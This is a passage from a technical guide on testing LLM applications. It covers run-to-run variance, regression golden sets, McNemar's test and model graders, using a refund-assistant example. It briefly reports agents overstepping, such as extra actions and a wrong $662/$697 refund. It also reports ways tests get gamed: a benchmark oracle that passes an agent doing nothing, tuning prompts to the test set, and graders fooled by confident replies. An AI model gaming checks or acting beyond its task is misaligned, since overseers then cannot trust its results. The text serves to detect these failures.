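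Those measurements come from two benchmarks for agents that search the web and use tools, with 64 runs per question for most models. The *intraclass correlation*, σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²), is the share of the variance that comes from differences between questions. It ranged from 0.30, for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, to 0.77. Mustahsan and colleagues argue that developers should trust a gain in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation also rises. That rule can mislead, because a much worse assistant can have a higher correlation. An assistant that handles every message correctly 95% of the time has a correlation of 0, because each message is equally likely to succeed. One that always handles the same half of the messages correctly and always fails on the rest has a correlation of 1.

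*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that the benefit of repeating each question shrinks quickly. If the questions' true pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, asking four times reduces it by half, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to get steadier results. At a lower temperature, a question that the model got right in only some runs may become one that it always or never gets right. In Miller's example, lowering the temperature removes the variation between runs but triples the variation between questions, which the developer can't reduce by repeating the same questions.

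Even different test cases may not be independent. A hundred rewordings of the kettle message share the same facts and are likely to succeed or fail together, so they form a *cluster*. Miller found that accounting for clusters made the standard error 1.9 times as large as the usual formula gives in a benchmark with the same mathematics questions in several languages, and three times as large in a benchmark with many questions about each text.

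The usual remedy is to treat each cluster as a unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. The standard correction for clusters becomes unreliable when there are few of them. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that intervals with this correction still missed the true rate too often, and they suggest a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster.

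### How much agents vary from run to run

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much coding agents' results vary between runs. They used the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of real software issues in which automated tests check whether a fix works. They ran each of the twelve combinations of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings through the whole benchmark ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

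The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. For example, Qwen3-32B in one of the harnesses solved between 21.4% and 26.4% of the tasks. At temperature 0, its scores still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. A developer who ran the benchmark once before a change and once after it could easily have seen a three-point difference even if the change had no effect.

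Small differences early in a run can decide the outcome. On one task at temperature 0, two attempts were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first attempt looked in a single file and inserted its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement with 80% power takes about nine passes through the benchmark for each agent, and that detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. These numbers assume that every pass uses the same 500 tasks. One agent averaged 31.4% on them, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points between passes. If each pass had used 500 new tasks of the same kind, the standard deviation would have been about 2.1 points. Repeating the benchmark therefore gives a more precise score on these tasks, but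 leaves much of the uncertainty about how the agent would score on others.

The averages also hide how inconsistent an agent can be on a single task. Another agent solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks per attempt. Over five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. The 15.5% figure matters more for a support assistant, because customers with the same problem should all get the right answer.

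Newer models and other kinds of work show similar variation. In *Business Arena* (2026), where agents run a business in a simulated market, 35% of the variation in scores was between runs of the same model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average but lost money in one of its ten runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another.

Such swings can have different causes. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) separates whether an agent makes a genuine attempt from how well it scores when it does. The shop could similarly count how often the assistant proposes a refund and, when it does, how often the amount is right.

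### Running fifty tests

A team with many cases may give each one its own statistical assertion. If the shop runs 50 independent tests and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

An update that changes nothing would then fail at least one test 92% of the time, and it would cause 2.5 false alarms on average. Developers would soon learn to ignore the failures or rerun the tests until they pass.

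The *Holm correction* limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least this bad if nothing has changed. The developer sorts the 50 p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49, and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Only the tests before that point count as failures.

This protection requires more runs. The smallest p-value must be at or below 0.001, and a single test at that level needs about 478 runs per version, instead of 214, to catch the fall from 0.90 to 0.80. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the tests that fail, which is reasonable if someone will look into each failure anyway. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, offers both corrections and applies them to every comparison the developer has made, not just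 the interesting ones, since leaving out the others would defeat the correction.

The shop could also decide whether to release based on one test of the overall pass rate, and use the individual cases to locate failures. This needs far fewer runs, but an average can hide a sharp fall in the pass rate for one kind of message.

### AgentAssay and its 86%

AgentAssay combines most of these methods: Wilson intervals, Wald's test, the Holm correction and the three verdicts. To report a regression between two versions, it requires a statistically significant difference and an observed fall of at least δ, the smallest fall that matters to the team. The second condition prevents alarms about trivial differences but weakens the test. If the true fall is exactly δ, the observed fall will be smaller than δ about half of the time, so the tool can report only about half of such regressions, whereas Bhardwaj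 states that it catches them with the planned power, for example 90%. Most of the others end as "inconclusive". A developer can avoid this by setting δ well below the fall that the test has to catch.

Some of the paper's worked examples don't match its formulas either. It says a fixed-size test needs about 109 runs to detect a fall in the rate from 0.90 to 0.80, but the formula it cites gives about 190. It also says the sequential test takes about 34 runs on average if the rate has fallen, but the calculation gives about 54.

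AgentAssay's main addition is the *behavioural fingerprint*, a list of 14 numbers that describes a run. They include how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its output was, whether an error occurred and what the run cost. Hotelling's T² test then compares the average fingerprints f̄ of the old and new versions:

T² = (n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)) (f̄₁ − f̄₂)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f̄₁ − f̄₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs, and S describes how much the fingerprints vary between runs of the same version. A large T² means the averages differ by more than this variation would explain.

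Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models on shopping, customer support and programming tasks, at a total cost of 227 dollars. One experiment, with four of the models, compared five ways of testing:

| Method | Average runs | Cost saved | Reported detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | – | 0% |
| Wald's test | 22 | 77.6% | 0% |
| Wald's test and fingerprints | 20.3 | 79.5% | 86% |
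| The same with an adaptive budget | 20.3 | 79.7% | 86% |
| All of these with stored traces | 0 | 100% | 94% |

Wald's test does reduce the number of runs needed, but these results come from an easy case. The test stopped after 22 runs every time because every run passed. An agent that sometimes fails needs more runs, and at the rates in the shop's example, the test cuts the number of runs by about half on average.

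The 100% saving comes from analysing recordings of earlier runs. Bhardwaj acknowledges that after a model update the recordings can serve only as the baseline, because the new model still has to be run.

The 0% and 86% need the most care to interpret. The pass rate stayed at 100% for every model and task, so any alarm from a pass/fail test would have been false. The fingerprints did differ, but the paper describes no deliberate change for them to reveal, and says that experiments with planted regressions are still in preparation. It also doesn't report how often the fingerprint test raises an alarm when it compares a version with itself, so some of the 86% could be false alarms. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes this check, using two samples from the same model. The text and tables of the paper that reports the 86% also disagree on the figure,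 giving 79% in some places.

Even a reliable fingerprint test would detect change, which is not always harmful. If a new model looks up the order twice before proposing a refund, its fingerprint changes, but the customer still gets the same 38 euros. If the model refunds order K25 instead of K52, the wrong customer gets the money, but the fingerprint hardly changes because the model uses the same tools in the same number of steps.

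Fingerprints could still help detect behaviour that the pass rate misses. An assistant that starts splitting a 180-euro refund into two 90-euro payments makes an extra tool call each time, which could show up in the fingerprint even if every label is correct. Someone would then have to read the runs to find out what the extra calls were for.

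## Golden-set regression tests

A *golden set* is a curated collection of inputs with reference answers or acceptance criteria. A team reruns it after each change. One entry for the support assistant might pair the cracked-kettle message with the label "refund" and a payment of 38 euros on order K52. This entry would catch an assistant that never pays refunds. Because the old and new versions answer the same messages, the developer can see which cases an update broke and which it fixed.

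### Where the cases come from

Some cases come from requirements. If the shop accepts returns for 30 days, the set needs a request on day 30 and another on day 31. It also needs messages that should not lead to a refund, such as a complaint about a kettle from another shop.

Other test cases come from past failures. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI*, part of a course for developers, recommends that the team owning a production incident write a test for it and keep the test in the suite. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a suite that grew from 59 to 133 scenarios over four weeks and about 20 releases as the developers found new edge cases.

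The rest come from real traffic, once the developers have removed personal data. A simple random sample would contain mostly common messages, so it helps to sample by *slice*, a subset of cases that share a meaningful feature, such as refund requests or messages in German. In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe a set of 110 questions for Tursio, a search product that turns questions into database queries. They drew the questions from hundreds of production workloads and sorted them into three levels of difficulty. For the middle level, they preferred questions that the product had got wrong.

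Someone also has to decide which answers count as correct. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a protocol for researchers who label text with models, recommends that two people label each item and resolve their disagreements. It suggests a mix of 60% typical items, 30% borderline ones and 10% edge cases. For the customer the app charged twice, the shop could accept either "refund" or "technical".

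*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) suggests 50 to 200 cases for a golden set, few enough to run on every change. A set built this way contains more rare and difficult messages than real traffic, so its pass rate doesn't estimate how often the assistant succeeds with customers.

### Versions and the release gate

A case in the shop's set might look like this:

```yaml
id: refund-017
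message: "My kettle arrived cracked. I'd like my money back."
order: {id: K52, price_paid: 38, status: delivered}
expect:
  labels: [refund]
  payments: [{order_id: K52, amount: 38}]
slices: [refund, damaged_goods]
source: incident 2026-03-14
refund_policy: 7
```

The last line records which version of the refund policy the answer is correct under. The developers keep the file in the same repository as the prompt. For every test run, they save the version of the set, the version of the prompt, the model identifier and the settings. If the pass rate drops from 87% to 83% after someone has added ten hard cases, they have to run the version from before the update on the new set to find out whether the update caused the drop.

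A *release gate* is a rule that blocks a change if the results are too poor. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running the golden set automatically whenever the model, the prompt, the retrieval ranking or the underlying documents change. In an example from *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), a prompt edit removed a reminder about a firm policy, and the measured rate of policy violations rose from 0 to 0.12. The developers reverted the edit.

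A change can also help one task and hurt another. When Commey added generic rules to the prompts of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the number of passes rose from 4 to 22 out of 30 on data extraction but fell from 26 to 9 out of 30 on answering questions with citations. Total passes rose from 30 to 31, so a gate based only on the total would have missed the drop.

Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe a gate for replacing a whole model. Their company, Verint, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. They first rejected models that couldn't keep to the required XML format. They then compared the remaining models with the old one on 200 public questions and a small internal set, counting "I don't know" separately from wrong answers, which they considered worse. They rejected any model whose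 90% interval for the change in correctness included a fall, so a new model passed only if there was good evidence that it was at least as correct as the old one. A gate that blocks only a statistically significant fall passes a model when the evidence is unclear, so a bad model gets through more easily when the set is small.

Few open-source projects appear to test model replacements this way. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) collected 5,139 code changes on GitHub that seemed to move away from retired models. Only 4.5% of their descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, although 11% of the changes added an assertion or evaluation line. Developers may run tests without mentioning them, and human reviewers judged only 62% of a sample to be real migrations. Kim also estimates that 82% of migrations away from already retired models came after the model's shutdown date. By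 then, nobody can run the old model on the golden set, so a team needs saved results from it to compare with.

### An early study of model updates

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, measured how model updates affected results on fixed sets of cases. They asked five GPT-3.5-era OpenAI models, released between March 2022 and September 2023, to label texts "toxic" or "non-toxic". The texts came from two datasets, one of 1,000 online comments and one of 174 GitHub discussions. They tried four prompts: a short instruction before the text, the same instruction after it, a detailed explanation of toxicity, and a short instruction with two examples.

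Counting every pair of an older and a newer model as a possible update gave ten updates and 80 combinations of update, prompt and dataset. Accuracy fell in 47 of the 80 (58.8%), and by more than five percentage points in 33 of those. The 80 results aren't independent, because the update from the first model to the last overlaps with the smaller steps between them.

Accuracy was also a poor measure for the online comments, only 41 of which were toxic. A program that labelled everything "non-toxic" would have scored 95.9%, higher than any combination in the study. The researchers report similar results for F1, a score that accounts for both missed toxic texts and false alarms.

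A *negative flip* is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Overall, 10.9% of predictions were negative flips. Accuracy rose in 33 combinations, but 29 of those still had at least one negative flip.

The researchers ran each text 20 times at a temperature of 0.7 to test whether negative flips occurred mainly where the model was already unsure. Flipped texts had less consistent answers on average, but 63.8% of the negative flips occurred on texts where the model had given the same answer all 20 times. A developer who watches only the cases with unstable results would therefore miss most of these flips.

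The effect of an update also depended on the prompt. Between two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, accuracy on the online comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the short instruction but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with the two-example prompt. Developers who used the model's general name got this update automatically. The detailed prompt worked best for the online comments on the first four models, but on the fifth it was 8.7 points behind the prompt with examples. The researchers recommend keeping old prompts because one may work better with a new model.

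In the GitHub dataset, 90% of the regressions were in toxic discussions, which made up 42.5% of the data. Toxic comments about code were 21.6% of the toxic discussions but 33.3% of the regressions among them, although that slice contained only 16 discussions, so its share of regressions is imprecise. Ma, Yang and Kästner conclude that tests should pass or fail by slice. Single cases switch between passing and failing too often to block a release each time, and overall accuracy doesn't show the developer what to fix.

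### Regressions in newer models

Negative flips still occur with newer models. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, changing only the model identifier. They counted a question as reliably changed if its pass rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

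| Update | Benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Questions reliably improved | Questions reliably regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
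| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every update made the model reliably worse at some questions, even when overall accuracy rose. The shares of questions that got worse are probably higher than on an ordinary workload, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks that the models had not yet mastered. The 3.9-point fall in instruction following shrank to 0.04 points when the checker ignored small differences in format, but an application whose parser needs the exact format would still be affected.

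The 50 runs also show the limits of a single run. When Xu and Wu compared one randomly chosen run per model, they saw a negative flip on only 87 of the 202 reliable regressions. About half of the 175 negative flips in the single runs were not reliable regressions. If 200 cases each pass 90% of the time with both models, comparing single runs would show about 18 broken cases and 18 fixed ones by chance alone.

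*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two pairs of small open models on 2,000 questions, with each model answering each question ten times. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 overall but did worse at physics, and Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 but did worse at law. The paper also reports that results changed reliably on 21% and 28% of the questions, but this is less convincing because a difference of two correct answers out of ten was enough to count. If both models get a question right half the time, chance produces a difference at least that large in about half of all comparisons.

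Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, published in July 2026, tested agents on 711 office tasks, such as cancelling a trip or correcting an employee's pay. Each model attempted each task five times, and an attempt passed only if the database ended in the state that experts had specified. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about four points lower than GPT-5.5, although it was ahead on seven of eight public benchmarks. The company ran the two models months apart, so it can't rule out that a hidden change in the provider's service contributed to the lower score.

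Across four comparisons between GPT-5.5 and versions of GPT-5.6, Toloka found 123 cases in which the old model passed at least four of its five attempts and the new one passed at most one. The reverse happened in 30 cases. In more than half of the 123, the new model did something extra, such as opening a duplicate ticket, or wrote a wrong value. In one case, it correctly calculated that a customer was owed $662 and then refunded $697. A test that checked only the calculation would have missed the error. A golden set that records the expected payments can catch this kind of misalignment as well as ordinary errors.

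Running the whole golden set is safer than trying to predict negative flips and running only the risky cases. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested possible predictors on updates of small open models and found that none was best for every update. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics, while measures of how far the old and new models' predictions differed helped more often on harder mathematics and code. Most customers of a hosted model can't calculate these measures anyway.

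### When accuracy rises and refunds get worse

Suppose the shop's golden set has 200 cases. The old model gets 170 right and the new one 174, so a gate that compares the totals lets the update through. Case by case, the results are:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 158 | 12 |
| Old model wrong | 16 | 14 |

The update broke 12 cases and fixed 16. *McNemar's test*, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only these 28 cases. If the update made no overall difference, a changed case is as likely to be broken as fixed, like the toss of a fair coin. With b broken cases, c fixed ones, and m the smaller of the two, the exact p-value is

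p = 2 × Σₖ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), for k from 0 to m,

where C(b + c, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of b + c. (If b and c are equal, p is 1.) In Python, `binomtest(12, 28).pvalue` gives 0.57, so the test finds no overall change.

The 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from about −3 to +7 percentage points, so the result doesn't prove that the new model is as good as the old one. Testing both models on the same 200 messages still gives a more precise comparison than testing each on a separate set of 200, because the easy and hard cases are the same for both. This pairing lowers the standard error from 3.5 points to 2.6.

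Before the update, the shop had decided to check refunds separately, because mistakes there cost money. The refund slice has 40 cases. The old model got 36 right and the new one gets 28, with nine broken and one fixed:

p = 2 × (1 + 10) / 1,024 ≈ 0.021

This is good evidence of a regression. In the other 160 cases, the update broke three and fixed 15, so the total number of passing cases rose despite the refund failures.

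Suppose the shop had planned to test five slices of 40 cases and treat them all alike. If refunds had the smallest p-value, the Holm correction would compare it with 0.05/5 = 0.01, so 0.021 would no longer be significant. If breaks and fixes were equally likely and ten cases changed in each slice, at least one slice would show a split this lopsided about 10% of the time. Nine broken refunds and none fixed would still have been significant after the correction, with a p-value of 0.004.

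The shop can keep this evidence by naming the refund slice as the deciding one before it sees any results, and using the other slices only to look for problems. If someone notices the drop on refund cases only while browsing the results, the p-value of 0.021 is misleading, because that person may have looked at dozens of slices. In that case, the shop should write new refund cases and test both models on them.

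Someone should read the nine broken cases and rerun them on both models, whatever the p-value. If the new model sends money to the wrong customer every time one of those cases is rerun, the shop can block the release even if the result for the whole slice isn't significant.

McNemar's test needs one result per case. If the shop runs each case five times, it shouldn't enter the runs as 1,000 separate pairs, because runs of the same case aren't independent. Toloka instead averages the five runs for each task, subtracts the old average from the new one, and treats each task as one observation.

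### When traffic changes

Refunds make up 20% of this golden set. If they also make up 20% of the shop's messages, the update raises accuracy from 85% to 87%. After Christmas, refunds might make up half of all messages. The old model would then get 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 83.75% ≈ 87% right, and the new one 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 91.25% ≈ 81%. The update lowers overall accuracy when refunds exceed about 27% of messages, even though the results on the golden set stay the same.

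Developers can correct for such shifts by weighting each slice by its share of recent traffic. Weighting doesn't help with kinds of messages that the set lacks. If the shop starts selling subscriptions, someone has to add cases about cancelling them. Reference answers can also become wrong. If the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, an assistant that correctly refuses a refund on day 20 will fail the old test.

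### Saturation and leakage

A set is *saturated* when nearly every case passes. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* treats this as normal for regression tests, which are meant to show when something has stopped working. It recommends a separate, harder set for measuring what a new model can do.

A golden set with only easy cases can miss real regressions. Toloka sorted its tasks into five groups by how often other models solved them. GPT-5.6 Sol, at medium reasoning effort, lost 7.9 and 5.4 points on two of the middle groups but only 1.3 on the easiest, and its score on the hardest barely changed. Developers should therefore keep some cases that the current model passes often but not always. Public benchmarks may have few such cases left. When Xu and Wu tried 30 questions from MMLU-Pro, a widely used knowledge test, only two had a pass rate between 10% and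 90% on any of their three models.

*Leakage* occurs when test cases end up in a model's training data. The model may reproduce memorized answers, so its score no longer measures how well it handles new messages. Suppose the true pass rate falls from 85% to 82%, but the new model was trained on 40 of the 200 cases and always passes them. Its expected score is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 82% = 85.6%, so the regression looks like a small improvement. Public benchmarks are most at risk, but a private set can leak too if someone publishes the repository or the provider trains on customers' requests.

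To check for leakage, the shop can write new cases of the same kind and difficulty but with different products, prices and wording. If the new model does much better on the old cases than on the new ones, and the old model doesn't, leakage is a likely explanation.

### Tuning the prompt to the set

Developers can cause a similar problem without any leak by editing prompts until every test passes. When Tripathi and colleagues tried newer models with Tursio's existing prompts, the pass rate on its regression tests fell from 100% with GPT-4-32k to 98% with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. They rewrote the prompts for GPT-4.1 and got back to 100%. Because their procedure is to edit the prompts and rerun the 110 questions until all of them pass, the final score doesn't show how the prompts would do on other questions. The 100% for GPT-4-32k had the same weakness, since the developers had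 written the original prompts for that model.

*GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility* (Ueno, Kogo and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the contents of regression tests as training data for automatic prompt optimisation. This saves work, but the team then has no independent test unless it sets other cases aside. Picking the highest-scoring of many prompts inflates the score even if none is better than the rest. If a developer tries 20 prompts that each have a true pass rate of 85%, and their errors are unrelated, the best one will typically score about 90% on 200 cases by luck.

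Casey and colleagues spotted a misleading gain because they had a second set of questions. An automatic optimiser produced a prompt that raised correctness by an estimated 8 points on their internal questions. On the public questions, the estimated change was −0.5 points, with an interval that included zero, so they didn't treat the prompt as a general improvement. A team with only one set can split it in half, use one half while editing prompts, and run the other half only before a release.

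### Regenerating the reference answers

When a new model's wording makes tests fail, the quickest way to make them pass is to save its replies as the new reference answers. In the shop's example, this would raise the number of cases marked correct from 174 to 200. The nine broken refunds would become the expected behaviour, and if a later model got them right, the test would report nine regressions.

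Reference answers are sometimes wrong. Casey and colleagues found that some were incomplete or incorrect, so their preferred automatic check compared replies with the source documents instead. Toloka's reviewers found a task that failed only because a timestamp lacked its time zone, and others in which the order of notifications affected the grade. Correcting a reference answer is reasonable if someone can give a reason that doesn't depend on what the new model wrote, such as a line in the refund policy. The reviewer shouldn't know which model produced which reply, and the developer should score both models again on the corrected set.

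## Models as graders of test output

A golden set can check the label and the payment for the cracked kettle exactly, but the message to the customer has many acceptable wordings. For outputs like this, a developer can use a *grader*, a language model that serves as the oracle by deciding whether an output is acceptable. Many papers call this "LLM-as-a-judge". A grader can read thousands of replies overnight, but it makes mistakes, and its provider can update it like any other model.

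### Building a grader

The developer starts with the criteria. "Is this a good reply?" leaves too much open, so a grader for the support assistant might use these instructions:

```python
GRADER_MODEL = "example-grader-2026-09-01"   # a dated version

RUBRIC = """You will see a customer's message, the order record, the refund
policy, the assistant's actions and its reply.
Answer PASS if all of these are true, otherwise FAIL:
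1. The reply agrees with the order record and the actions.
2. The reply answers the customer's question.
3. The reply promises nothing that the policy rules out.
Answer UNKNOWN if the material is not enough to decide."""
```

Because the grader is given the assistant's actions, it can reject a reply that reports a refund the assistant never made. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends allowing an answer such as UNKNOWN, so that the grader doesn't produce a verdict without evidence.

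This grader uses *single scoring*, which means it judges one output at a time, and its verdicts add up to a pass rate. In a *pairwise comparison*, the grader compares the old and new assistants' replies to the same message and picks the better one. This can reveal small differences, but it doesn't show whether either reply is acceptable. For example, the grader picks a winner even if both assistants tell the customer to switch the kettle off and on again.

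The next step is to calibrate the grader. People label a sample of outputs as good or bad, the grader scores the same sample, and the developer compares the results. Overall agreement can mislead, because a grader that accepts everything agrees with people 95% of the time if 95% of the outputs are good. The developer therefore needs both the share of good outputs that the grader accepts (its *sensitivity*) and the share of bad outputs that it rejects (its *specificity*). A developer who revises the criteria to improve these numbers needs to measure them again on labelled outputs that weren't used in the revision. The developer then keeps the grader's model version, instructions and settings fixed and saves them with every score.

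### Rules, final states and people

Testers should use ordinary code to grade whatever it can. A rule can check that the assistant refunded 38 euros on order K52, and a *final-state check* can compare the whole database after a run with the expected one. Both take little compute and are repeatable, but neither evaluates the reply, so an assistant that makes the right refund but insults the customer would pass. People can judge the reply and the unclear cases, but they are slow.

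Many production teams still use human review. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), published in 2026 as *Characterizing Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed developers of deployed agents. Of the 31 respondents who answered the question about evaluation, 74% used human review, 52% used model graders and 42% used rules. Respondents could choose several methods, so the 74% figure does not show that they depended "primarily" on people, as the paper says. With only 31 answers, the 95% interval for that figure runs from about 57% to 86%. The sample also leans towards the researchers' professional networks.

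All the interviewed teams that used graders combined them with human review. For two of these teams, the grader gave a confidence score for each response, and experts read the responses with low scores and a random sample of the rest.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compared three ways of deciding whether a business agent had completed its task. For one agent, the model grader alone was right in 75.6% of cases, people alone in 67.9%, and people working with the grader in 82.1%. The study gives no confidence intervals, so the ranking is uncertain.

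### A final-state check that graded itself

An oracle without a language model can also be badly wrong. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) audits the oracle of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer and changes a database through tools. The oracle finds the expected final state by resetting the database and running the reference solution on it, but it never restores the state the agent left.

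The first verdict is unaffected, because the oracle records the agent's database before the reset. But if a harness requests a second verdict, the oracle compares the reference solution with itself, so an agent that says goodbye without doing anything passes the database check. Other developers had already reported this side effect. Chen's own harness triggered the fault by scoring each run after it had ended, and the audit measured the consequences.

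The 4,320 runs covered 30 retail tasks, four agents, six models playing the customer, two languages and three repetitions. When Chen replayed every recorded tool call on a clean database, the number of runs that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Each agent lost between 24 and 34 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third, so a team relying on the original scores could have picked the wrong agent, although the original lead was too small to be meaningful.

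Chen also tested whether simple checks would catch a faulty oracle. For example, a run in which the agent does nothing must fail, and the reference solution must pass. Scoring a run twice must give the same verdict and leave the same data. Eight such checks detected 54 of 57 planted faults that changed the oracle's behaviour. None caught an oracle that accepts a required number inside a longer one, which in the shop would accept "380 euros" where the answer is 38. Chen wrote the faults, so the detection rate may not hold for other faults, and the method didn't work on a second benchmark because an outside harness couldn't rebuild its reference states. The shop can still easily copy the known-answer checks by giving its grader a few plainly right and a few plainly wrong replies before every test.

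### Correcting for the grader's errors

Let θ be the true pass rate, q₁ the grader's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The grader accepts some good outputs and some bad ones, so the observed pass rate is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Suppose the grader accepts 95% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones. Then q₁ = 0.95, q₀ = 0.80 and p = 0.20 + 0.75θ. Solving the general equation for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

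An observed pass rate of 0.90 therefore means a true rate of 0.70/0.75 ≈ 0.933. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

The factor 0.75 makes any true drop appear a quarter smaller. If the assistant's true pass rate falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the observed rate falls only from 0.875 to 0.80. With the error rates used earlier, detecting this drop takes about 410 runs per version instead of 214. The correction doesn't reduce the number of runs needed, because dividing by 0.75 enlarges the drop and the noise by the same factor.

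The shop also has to estimate q₀ and q₁, which adds more uncertainty. With n graded runs, and m₀ bad and m₁ good outputs in the labelled sample, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

For 200 graded runs and a labelled sample of 100 good and 100 bad outputs, the 95% interval is 0.933 ± 0.077. When most outputs pass, Lee and colleagues advise labelling more good outputs than bad ones. Labelling 164 good and 36 bad outputs instead narrows the interval only slightly, to ± 0.070.

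If the shop ignored the grader and had people label 200 randomly chosen outputs instead, the interval would be about ± 0.035. Lee and colleagues likewise found that on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of replies, none of the seven graders they examined gave a more precise estimate than direct human evaluation with the same number of labels. GPT-4.1-mini did give a more precise estimate on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. For a task like the shop's, therefore, a grader saves labelling mainly if the developer can reuse the same error rates across many versions.

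### When the tested model changes the errors

Reusing the grader's error rates is safe only if they are the same for every model's outputs. Suppose the shop's new model writes more confident replies, and the grader accepts 60% of its bad outputs instead of 20%. If the true pass rate falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the observed rate still rises from 0.875 to 0.88. Correcting the observed rate with the old error rates gives 0.907, so the regression looks like a slight improvement.

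Fiedler (2026) found a reversal like this in real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But one grader, Mistral Large, gave Gemma a raw score 12.7 points lower than Qwen's. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

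The result got worse because the correction divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, and dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch between the models. This denominator is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts good and bad outputs equally often. Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The correction can also produce impossible values. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected accuracies were above 100%.

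Fiedler got better results with a method that needs labelled outputs from each model. The method takes the human pass rate on those outputs and adjusts it by the difference between the grader's scores on the full test and on the labelled part. For the biology questions, it put Gemma ahead but overestimated the lead at about 15 points. After an update, the shop therefore needs labels for both the old and new models' outputs. If the grader's error rates clearly differ between the two models, neither the raw nor the corrected comparison is very reliable.

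### Position, length and self-preference

Known biases suggest when these error rates will differ. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, changed irrelevant details in pairwise comparisons and counted how many more verdicts changed than when the same prompt was sent twice. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 and 21 more verdicts in 100 for two older OpenAI models, but at most 6 in 100 for five models from 2026. Asking in both orders and averaging the results is still a simple safeguard.

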